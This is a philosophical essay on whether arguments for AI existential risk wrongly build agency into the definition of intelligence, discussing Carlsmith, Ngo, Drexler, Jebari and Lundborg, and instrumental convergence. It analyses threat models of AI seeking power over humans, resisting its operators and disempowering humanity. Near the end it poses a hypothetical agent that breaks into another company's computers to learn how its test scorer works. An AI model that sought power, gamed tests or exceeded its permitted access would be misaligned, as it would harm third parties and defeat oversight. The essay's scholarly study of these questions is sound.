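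Intelligence and values may be harder to separate in machines that people can build. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it completely separates the two. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a serious objection if AI systems acquire their abilities in a similar way, but a network that learns to predict old newspaper articles has no such needs. Even if the objection did apply to AI, it would only partly support critics of the risk argument. Intelligent systems would tend to have values, but those values could still conflict with ours. The link between intelligence and values would also rest on evidence about how intelligence develops, not on a definition.

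Both premises can therefore use "intelligence" in the same sense, as skill at finding effective means to many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. The orthogonality thesis is plausible in this sense, at least as a claim about what is possible in principle. The singularity claim may be true in this sense too, but whether anyone can build such a system and whether people could control it don't depend on what the word means. Müller and Cannon haven't shown that the argument must use the word in two senses.

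### Superintelligence at a single goal

The singularity claim is harder to defend if intelligence means skill at achieving one's own goals, however narrow they are. In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg (2020) argue that a specialized AI can't turn itself into a general agent merely by improving itself. In a preprint of the article, they call it an "unfortunate mistake" to treat agency as an aspect of intelligence. They consider a thermostat a very specialized agent and a dog a general one, because a dog's desires guide it in many different situations. General agents such as cats need not be superintelligent, and AlphaZero, which plays chess better than any human, is superintelligent with respect to its goal without being a general agent.

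Jebari and Lundborg's argument depends on what they call productive desires, which can direct behaviour in many kinds of situation. They hold that a system can acquire new desires by itself only from those it already has, and that less productive desires can't generate more productive ones. A hungry rabbit that sees some salad acquires a desire to eat it. On their account, AlphaZero desires only to get the pieces on a digital board into a winning position, and from this it can derive a desire to move a particular pawn. If it wanted to win chess matches, it would have a reason to persuade people to play against it. With only its narrower desire, AlphaZero would never start looking for electricity, however well it played.

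Jebari and Lundborg don't apply this to a system that wants to maximize the number of paperclips in the world, since that desire is already very productive. If the system came to believe that people would try to stop it, it could form a desire to remove the threat. Jebari and Lundborg think nobody is likely to build such a system by accident, but they don't defend this claim in detail.

In *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence*, Richard Ngo objects to their use of "superintelligent". Their published article misquotes Legg and Hutter's definition, writing "its goals" instead of "goals", and this error would let a rock count as superintelligent. Requiring the system to outperform humans doesn't fix this. An agent whose goal is never to do anything would outperform every human, since people eventually have to eat and sleep, yet it needs no ability to plan or remember.

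The preprint doesn't contain the misquotation. It describes intelligence as an agent's ability to change the world in accordance with its desires, without citing Legg and Hutter. Correcting the quotation therefore means that Jebari and Lundborg can't cite Legg and Hutter for support, but it doesn't affect their argument about desires. Ngo's example of the idle agent is a stronger objection because it also applies to their own definition.

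Ngo also points out that a system can acquire desires when something modifies it. A network that learns to play the computer game StarCraft starts with no desires and ends up with a desire to win, because a training program keeps adjusting it. In a complex enough environment, training might produce a general agent. Jebari and Lundborg accept that outside influences, such as a programmer or natural selection, can create new desires. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the training program is an outside influence on the agent or part of it.

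The argument for existential risk needs a system with both wide competence and a goal of its own, and neither meaning of intelligence guarantees both. If intelligence is a system's ability to achieve its own goals, a superintelligent system has goals by definition, but they may be as narrow as winning at chess. If it is the ability to achieve goals in general, a superintelligent system is competent at many tasks, but none of the goals has to be its own. This supports Ngo's view that one has to separate agency from intelligence, and so move beyond Legg and Hutter's definition.

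### Russell's warning about fixed objectives

Russell's definition contains the assumption about goals most plainly, since it refers to what an entity wants, and he is open about it. As Müller and Cannon quote him, he writes that AI has adopted a "standard model" in which "we build optimising machines, we feed objectives into them, and off they go". The objective then stays the same however capable the machine becomes. Russell calls the resulting danger the "King Midas problem", after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and whose food then turned to gold too.

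His warning is therefore about the assumption itself. Someone who doubts that future AI systems will have fixed objectives can reject the warning for that reason, without first uncovering a hidden premise.

People can talk past each other even when one of them states his assumptions. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, an online essay, describes a debate on whether AI poses an existential risk. Mitchell argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what we mean when we give it incomplete instructions. She said a machine that used up all the energy in the universe on a simple task would lack common sense and so should not be called superhuman. Russell replied that powerful systems could pursue harmful goals as well as beneficial ones, and that it is very hard to specify what we mean by "good" in a single objective.

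The essay, which gives one listener's interpretation of the debate, concludes that Russell used "intelligent" for the power to influence the future flexibly, while Mitchell used it for something closer to friendliness or helpfulness. If that is right, a dangerous machine wouldn't count as intelligent in Mitchell's sense, but this wouldn't prevent anyone from building one. The debaters could have avoided the problem by asking whether a machine might be powerful in Russell's sense and unhelpful in Mitchell's, which doesn't depend on what "intelligent" means. Svarc's criticism of a later argument by Cappelen and colleagues doesn't depend on it either, because it disputes whether "extremely powerful" AI systems would come into destructive conflict with humanity.

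### The argument read in two ways

The standard argument, as Müller and Cannon reconstruct it, has a gap whichever meaning of intelligence one chooses. Neither premise includes the claim that a superintelligent AI will have a goal. Any level of intelligence may be compatible with any goal, but a particular intelligent system may still have no goal.

We can add this missing step to the argument and use the instrumental convergence thesis to explain why so many goals would be dangerous. We can then test the argument by reading "intelligent" first as "having a high Υ" and then as "good at answering questions".

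| Step | High Υ | Good at answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI far more intelligent than people is a realistic prospect | Uncertain, since nobody can calculate Υ | Easier to support, because examiners can test it |
| Such a system pursues a final goal | Not by definition | Not by definition |
| The goal could be almost anything | Only if it gives the system a reason to collect reward | Yes |
| The system would benefit from survival and resources | For many goals | For many goals, if it has one |
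| People could not control it | Plausible if it can act in the world | Doesn't follow |

On the first reading, much of the argument still holds, but two steps need more support. The first is the step to agency. A system with a high Υ collects rewards in many environments, which helps to show that it is an agent, but it could still be an enormous table of stored answers. The argument therefore also needs a reason to think that a machine of realistic size would plan. The second is the orthogonality thesis, which becomes weaker because a system that cares only about paperclips can't score high unless it collects rewards in order to make paperclips later.

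A high score alone does not make a system uncontrollable either. The score measures performance across many environments that respond to the system's actions, so a high scorer could probably deal with people who tried to stop it. But it would need some way to affect them, and the definition does not specify what engineers have connected it to. It also might not want to survive, since an ideal reward-seeker that expects only negative rewards would prefer to die.

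If "intelligent" means "good at answering questions", the argument fails at the step about goals. A system may produce an excellent plan for making paperclips without having any goal of seeing it carried out. People could misuse the plan, but the goal would be theirs. Superintelligence remains possible under this definition, and even Good's intelligence explosion doesn't clearly require an agent. Drexler's report for the Future of Humanity Institute describes AI services that automate AI research and help develop further services, guided by concrete human goals. This improvement takes place across many systems rather than inside a single agent.

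A tool loop can give the question-answering system a way to act, and training may give it goals. The argument can then continue, but it depends on facts about the loop, the training and the system's behaviour.

An argument that used both meanings of "intelligence" could assume that AI is an agent without showing it. For example, a writer could cite exam results to show that superintelligent AI is close, and then apply the orthogonality thesis as if the exams had also shown that the AI pursues a goal. Müller and Cannon's reconstruction allows this mistake, because Bostrom's definition of superintelligence can fit a system that only answers questions, while his orthogonality thesis is about agents. But their reconstruction is a short summary by critics, and the full argument may include the missing step about goals.

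## Risk arguments that state agency as a separate premise

The short argument that Müller and Cannon criticize lacks the premise that a superintelligent AI will pursue a goal. Some longer arguments for AI risk include this premise and support it with claims about engineering and economics. The premise could still be false, but that would be an ordinary mistake, not the one in step 5 of the charge.

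### Carlsmith's three properties

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues in six steps that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, labels the steps, which makes it easier to see where agency comes in:

1. Possibility: people will be able to build powerful, agentic AI systems at an acceptable cost.
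2. Incentives: they will have strong reasons to do so.
3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Power seeking: some of these systems will seek power over humans, with large effects.
5. Disempowerment: this will grow until humanity has lost control for good.
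6. Catastrophe: that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith includes agency in "Possibility" and explains under "Incentives" why he expects it. In 2021 he gave "Possibility" a probability of about 65 per cent and the whole argument about 5 per cent, which he raised to more than 10 per cent a year later. He estimated each probability assuming that the earlier steps are true, so a reader who thinks such systems are half as likely to be feasible, but agrees with his other estimates, would halve the overall risk. If agency came from a definition, the argument would not give readers a probability for it that they could dispute.

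Carlsmith uses "more intelligent than humans" to mean better at things like planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering. He says he means nothing broader, such as "achieving objectives", and invites readers who dislike the word "intelligent" to replace it with the list. Planning is on the list as an ability, and a system can be good at planning journeys without having the objective of making one. He introduces agency separately, as the pursuit of objectives guided by a model of the world.

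The systems he worries about have three properties. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, political strategy, hacking and persuasion. Agentic planning means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that these models are good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

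A system can have one property without another. Carlsmith considers AlphaGo an agentic planner without strategic awareness, because its model covers only the Go board. A forest fire spreads reliably without planning. A language model may write an excellent business plan when a user asks for one, but that alone isn't agentic planning, because the model need not have chosen its words to promote an objective.

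A system can meet the planning condition even if it has no objective until somebody gives it a task, and even if it can only answer questions. Carlsmith also doesn't require any particular mechanism inside the system, as long as treating it as a planner predicts its behaviour well enough. By that standard, Block's gigantic table of stored answers could count as a planner if it reliably behaved like one. The table is less of a problem for an argument about risk than it was for inferring planning from a high universal intelligence score, because a table that did everything a dangerous planner would do would be just as dangerous.

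### Why planning might come with capability

Carlsmith begins with reasons to doubt that advanced AI will plan. Tasks such as translating text or classifying proteins don't seem to require planning, and specialized systems may need less of it than general ones. Developers may also avoid building systems that plan because such systems are risky or might deserve moral concern. He expects many systems to lack the three properties, and thinks systems with all three may never matter much.

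He expects planners anyway, mainly because they are useful. People who run a company or an experiment have to choose actions based on the results they expect, often in unfamiliar situations. An AI system that can't do this can take over only part of their work. Strategic awareness is useful too, because negotiating for a company requires understanding what the other side wants and could do.

Training a general planner and then adapting it to each task may also be the cheapest way to automate many tasks. If so, developers would have an incentive to build planners even if customers would pay more for systems that don't plan. Planning could even develop without anyone intending it, since a system with enough training in predicting text might come to plan how it works out its predictions.

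Of these reasons, Carlsmith gives usefulness the most weight, and he would find it a "substantial source of comfort" if planners turned out not to be uniquely useful. He also warns against overconfidence about this, because he thinks people have a poor record when they claim that AI will need an ability because humans use it for the same task. For example, people might have expected a program to need high-level planning to play the computer game StarCraft well, but when Carlsmith wrote, it was unclear whether the best program planned at all.

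Several systems may also share the planning. To replace a chief executive, a company could use one system to propose plans, another to predict their effect on earnings, a third to predict whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth to divide them into tasks. None of the four tries to increase the company's earnings, but together they plan how to do so. Human employees could do some of these jobs and monitor the rest. Carlsmith thinks this might help, but he also thinks companies would be under pressure to replace the employees once they slowed the work down.

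### Ngo on agency as a product of training

Richard Ngo, who objected to Jebari and Lundborg's use of "superintelligent", similarly separates agency from intelligence in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). *Distilled—AGI Safety from First Principles*, a summary by another writer, quotes the premises of his argument. One is that we will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, and the next is that those AIs "will be autonomous agents which pursue large-scale goals". If "intelligent" already meant "agent", much of the second premise would be redundant.

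Ngo first distinguishes what a system is good at from the goals it has. Evolution selected insects for behaviour that keeps a colony going, but no insect needs to have the colony's survival as its goal. Similarly, a program could be very good at making money on the stock market without any understanding of what money does. Universal intelligence measures only what a system is good at, by its success at whatever the environment rewards.

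He then lists six traits that make a system goal-directed. Each is a matter of degree, and a system can have a lot of one and little of another.

| Trait | What the system does | Example of a system that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and affects it | A physics model whose picture of the world leaves out the model itself |
| Planning | Considers many sequences of actions, including long ones | A question-answerer that only ever splits a question into parts |
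| Consequentialism | Chooses between plans by their outcomes | A system that follows rules whatever the result |
| Scale | Takes distant and long-term effects into account | An agent that cares only about small, local events |
| Coherence | Works as a whole towards the plan it judges best | A person with conflicting goals |
| Flexibility | Changes its plans when circumstances change | A system that carries out a plan but can't rethink it |

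A calculator probably has none of these six traits, while a satellite navigation system has a little consequentialism, because it routes drivers around traffic jams. Ngo can imagine language models that answer questions no human can answer and still have none of the traits. He compares them to the human visual system, which does difficult and useful work without having goals of its own.

Ngo concludes that agency is a set of abilities and "won't arise without selection for it" in training. As one piece of evidence, though not proof, he cites Moravec's paradox, a rule of thumb that what people find hardest is often easiest for machines, and the reverse. By this reasoning, scientific research might be easier to automate than something as basic to humans as desire.

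He also gives the opposing argument. Humans became intelligent by pursuing goals in an open-ended world, and developers may have to train AI in a similar way, for example in complex simulations. Systems that think ahead would do better there, so training would favour agency whether or not developers wanted it. Both arguments are about what training selects for, so neither depends on a definition of intelligence.

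### The property that instrumental convergence needs

Carlsmith introduces the instrumental convergence thesis into his argument only after the three properties. If a system has all three, and problems with its objectives lead it to do things its designers didn't intend, he expects that it will, by default, seek power in unintended ways in at least some circumstances.

Carlsmith points out that one part of this claim is true almost by definition. By "power" he means roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives, so power is useful for most objectives. But no definition establishes that money, computers and electricity are power in this sense, or that a particular system will seek them. He describes the whole thesis as an empirical claim and as one of the places where his argument is most likely to mislead.

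Carlsmith's example of an exception is a system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power only to town A during storms. It could plan this carefully without ever considering seizing more computers or resisting its operators. Carlsmith says it would be great news if designers could train such a system, but he is doubtful that they can, because the system would have to keep overlooking an advantage that its own model of the world makes obvious.

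An experiment by OpenAI gives the thesis some support. Two teams of AI players learned hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but both learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. Controlling resources can therefore become an intermediate goal even when it isn't directly rewarded. The result is weaker evidence about planning, because it isn't clear how far the players planned. Carlsmith also notes that nobody was trying to discourage them from taking control of the objects.

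Ngo thinks the thesis leads to danger only for agents whose final goals are large enough in scale to benefit from power, and which pursue power even when this has extreme results. To see why scale matters, suppose a robot can make 10 deliveries a day, or spend a whole day acquiring a second robot that works equally fast. If its goal covers only today, acquiring the second robot means 0 deliveries instead of 10. If its goal covers 100 days, acquiring the second robot on the first day means 1,980 deliveries instead of 1,000. The robot can be equally good at planning in both cases.

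Ngo expects AI systems trained on small tasks to develop goals that generalize to a larger scale. His example is humans, some of whom devote their lives to influencing events centuries ahead, although evolution never favoured people who cared about such events. The worry is reasonable, though it relies on a single species.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has examined how far the thesis holds across goals. An agent whose only goal is to bring somebody milk as soon as possible has no use for new technology or great wealth, because acquiring them would delay the milk. He finds that an agent with randomly chosen desires tends to prefer choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires intact and leave more options open later. But such a tendency can be weak, and an agent does not always take an option that would help it.

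AI systems will not have randomly chosen desires either. Companies will want them to pursue the sort of goals companies have, many of which are easier to achieve with money and influence, but will also train them not to seize either without permission. The thesis therefore applies only to a system that chooses actions for their effects and has goals large enough to make seeking power worthwhile. A system can score high on any of the measures of intelligence discussed earlier without having either property.

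### High capability without a single agent

Some researchers agree that superintelligent agents would be dangerous but deny that superintelligent AI has to consist of agents. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky made an early proposal of this kind, which he called "tool AI". Carlsmith describes it as suggesting a contrast between AI that acts directly in the world and AI that produces predictions or designs that people can choose to act on.

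Carlsmith replies that the contrast may not rule out planning. A very sophisticated forecasting system might have to decide which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to pursue, and it could plan those decisions. He is probably right that this would count as agentic planning by his definition. But a plan for forecasting tomorrow's weather has little of what Ngo calls scale, so it gives the system little reason to seek power. A tool may therefore plan in some ways without meeting the conditions of the instrumental convergence thesis.

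Drexler's alternative is a large collection of AI services whose products include agents. In a 2018 talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said he avoided the term AGI because "when people say AGI they mean AGI agent". This is the closest he comes to the charge in its simplest form, although it concerns how people use a term, not any particular argument.

His 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, criticizes the rational-agent model in more detail. It says that even trivial agents can satisfy the standard conditions of rationality, and that a system of rational agents need not maximize anything as a whole. It also says that studies of future AI tacitly borrow assumptions from biology. For instance, an animal has to stay alive, but a translation program can stop after translating a page.

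Some proponents of risk arguments also support the objection about triviality. Ngo writes that practically any behaviour can be described as maximizing some utility function, so the description is of little use in predicting what powerful AI will do. Carlsmith says he doesn't assume that planners maximize expected utility. The objection therefore applies to arguments that infer danger from utility functions alone, not to Carlsmith's or Ngo's. An argument that relied on Hutter's remark that nearly every aspect of intelligence "can be formulated as goal driven" would be open to it.

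Drexler gives translation as an example of a safe service that could be superintelligent. The program may need to know an enormous amount about the world to choose the right words, but its task ends once it has translated the text. He also uses the orthogonality thesis against the usual risk argument. If any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, it can be combined with goals that have narrow limits on time and resources, and an agent gains nothing by seeking power to achieve those.

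That argument shows that developers could choose limited goals, not that they will. Many services together can also form a larger agent, as the systems that replace the chief executive do. Drexler answers that services can have opposing jobs. One might propose a plan and another get credit for finding faults in it, so that the whole doesn't pursue a single goal. Whether a collection of services acts like an agent then depends on how people organize it, which Carlsmith could accept.

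More recently, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed separating capability from agency in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They report that the leading companies are increasingly focused on building generalist agents that can plan, act and pursue goals in almost all the tasks people do. They propose a non-agentic "Scientist AI", designed to explain the world instead of acting in it, as a possible safer path. A Scientist AI would be a contradiction in terms if "intelligent" meant "goal-directed agent". Their warning about agents and their proposal both require that a system can be intelligent without being an agent.

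### Whether people would settle for tools

In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, the writer Gwern Branwen says that "autonomous agent AIs are what we and the free market *want*". He argues that people want to arrive without driving, rather than get good advice about which route to take. He thinks laws and fear of accidents may slow the adoption of agents, but the pressure to build them will always be there.

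Ngo expects similar pressure even on systems that only answer questions. In his view, people could get far more out of a system that wanted them to understand things than out of one that only gave accurate answers. He thinks most safety researchers would still prefer to build less agentic systems first and use them to help make later agents safe.

Drexler disagrees about the incentives. He argues in his report that powerful general agents offer no compelling value over services, and that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. After language models arrived, he still held this view, but he thought general agents were easier to build than he had expected and likely to appear. Bengio and colleagues' description of what the companies are doing fits Branwen's prediction better than Drexler's original hopes.

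*Bounded Alignment* (2025) says that most work in AI implicitly assumes the aim is to provide tools for human goals, rather than to create autonomous entities with goals of their own. If so, the field usually assumes nearly the opposite of what the charge claims. But a system can also fall between a tool and an autonomous entity. The passenger in a driverless taxi chooses the destination, and the car decides how to drive there, because nobody could specify every turn of the wheel in advance.

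The taxi example comes from Chai and Railton (2025), *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026. They argue that agency is a core part of how systems become more intelligent, not an extra that engineers add to an intelligent system. An agent acts on its expectations, so each action tests them, and an unexpected result gives the agent a reason to correct them. In nature, they write, intelligence could emerge only together with the agency needed to sustain it.

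One of Chai and Railton's AI examples is AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and, according to its developers, improved as they removed human input. Their other examples show the limits of the argument. Chai and Railton say that AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, is not typically considered an agent because it only predicts. They also describe most current AI systems as essentially next-token predictors, though these increasingly generalize to new uses. If so, a system can learn a great deal from data without acting.

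Learning by acting is also different from having goals after training. AlphaZero learned by playing moves on a simulated board, and nothing in that training would have given it goals beyond the game. The argument from learning is therefore evidence that developers will train systems through action, but it doesn't show how broad those systems' goals will be.

A third reply is that even if a company sold only a predictor, its customers could put it in an action loop. In Drexler's later view, a language model without goals can still play a character who has them, and in effect become a system that pursues them. This makes tool AI and Scientist AI harder to rely on as safeguards, because someone has to stop other people from turning the system into an agent. The possibility that they will do so doesn't make the predictor an agent beforehand.

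### What the systems of 2026 add

Ngo wrote in 2020 that agency would not arise unless training selected for it. By 2026 developers were selecting for it, since they trained leading models by reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks and sold them as systems that use tools. The main open questions about these models are how much agency they have and how large their goals are. Chai and Railton write that people still set most of the goals, while the systems form sub-goals and carry out the plans.

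Sub-goals alone could cause trouble. For example, an AI agent taking a test might break into another company's computers to find out how the test's scorer works.

If an agent went well beyond what its developers intended in order to learn how its scorer works, that would be evidence for the agency premise. Knowing how a scorer works helps an agent score highly on almost any task, so it is a natural intermediate goal. The behaviour would be weaker evidence for a large final goal, because the agent's interest in the scorer may end with the test. Investigators would also have to infer the agent's motive, and the same behaviour can fit more than one.

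We would learn little about intelligence itself from such a break-in, because the developers were running the model as an agent. The break-in would not show how an equally capable model would behave if it only answered questions. Someone who defined intelligence as predictive ability could accept that the break-in happened without changing the definition.

### Which risk arguments the charge reaches

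Carlsmith offers to replace "intelligent" with a list of abilities, and the same replacement can test other arguments. If an argument still gives a reason to expect goal-directed agents after the replacement, that reason doesn't depend on the word "intelligent".

Carlsmith's argument doesn't derive agency from the definition of intelligence. It expects AI systems to be planners because of how useful planners are, what they cost and how training works. Ngo's argument also treats agency separately, and allows for highly intelligent systems without it. Branwen's claim about the market doesn't need the word "intelligence". A critic may reject all three as bad forecasts, but that dispute is about engineering and business.

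Müller and Cannon's short version doesn't pass as it stands, because it gives no reason to think the machines will have a goal. Carlsmith or Ngo could supply one, so the argument is incomplete but can be repaired. An argument from AIXI would do worse if it held that the most intelligent possible system maximizes reward and that superintelligent AI will therefore do much the same. The replacement would leave it with no support, because AIXI is the most intelligent possible system only by definition.

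Chai and Railton's claim that systems learn by acting is about evidence, so it doesn't build agency into the definition of intelligence. But they also write that we can credit a system with a problem-solving capacity of its own partly because it keeps adjusting to "feedback from doing". By that standard, a network that never acts and never changes after training on old text would lack part of what they call intelligence, however well it answered questions. An argument that used this standard to show that highly intelligent AI will be an agent would therefore presuppose agency in its definition of intelligence.

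The word "agent" can cause the same problem as "intelligent". Chai and Railton cite a survey by IBM and Morning Consult in which 99 per cent of 1,000 developers of business AI said they were exploring or developing AI agents. In business, "agent" may cover any language model that can use tools, such as one that files invoices. The survey is good evidence that companies want action loops, but not that 99 per cent of these developers are working on systems with strategic awareness or large-scale goals. A writer who used it to support the second claim would be inferring dangerous agents from the word alone.
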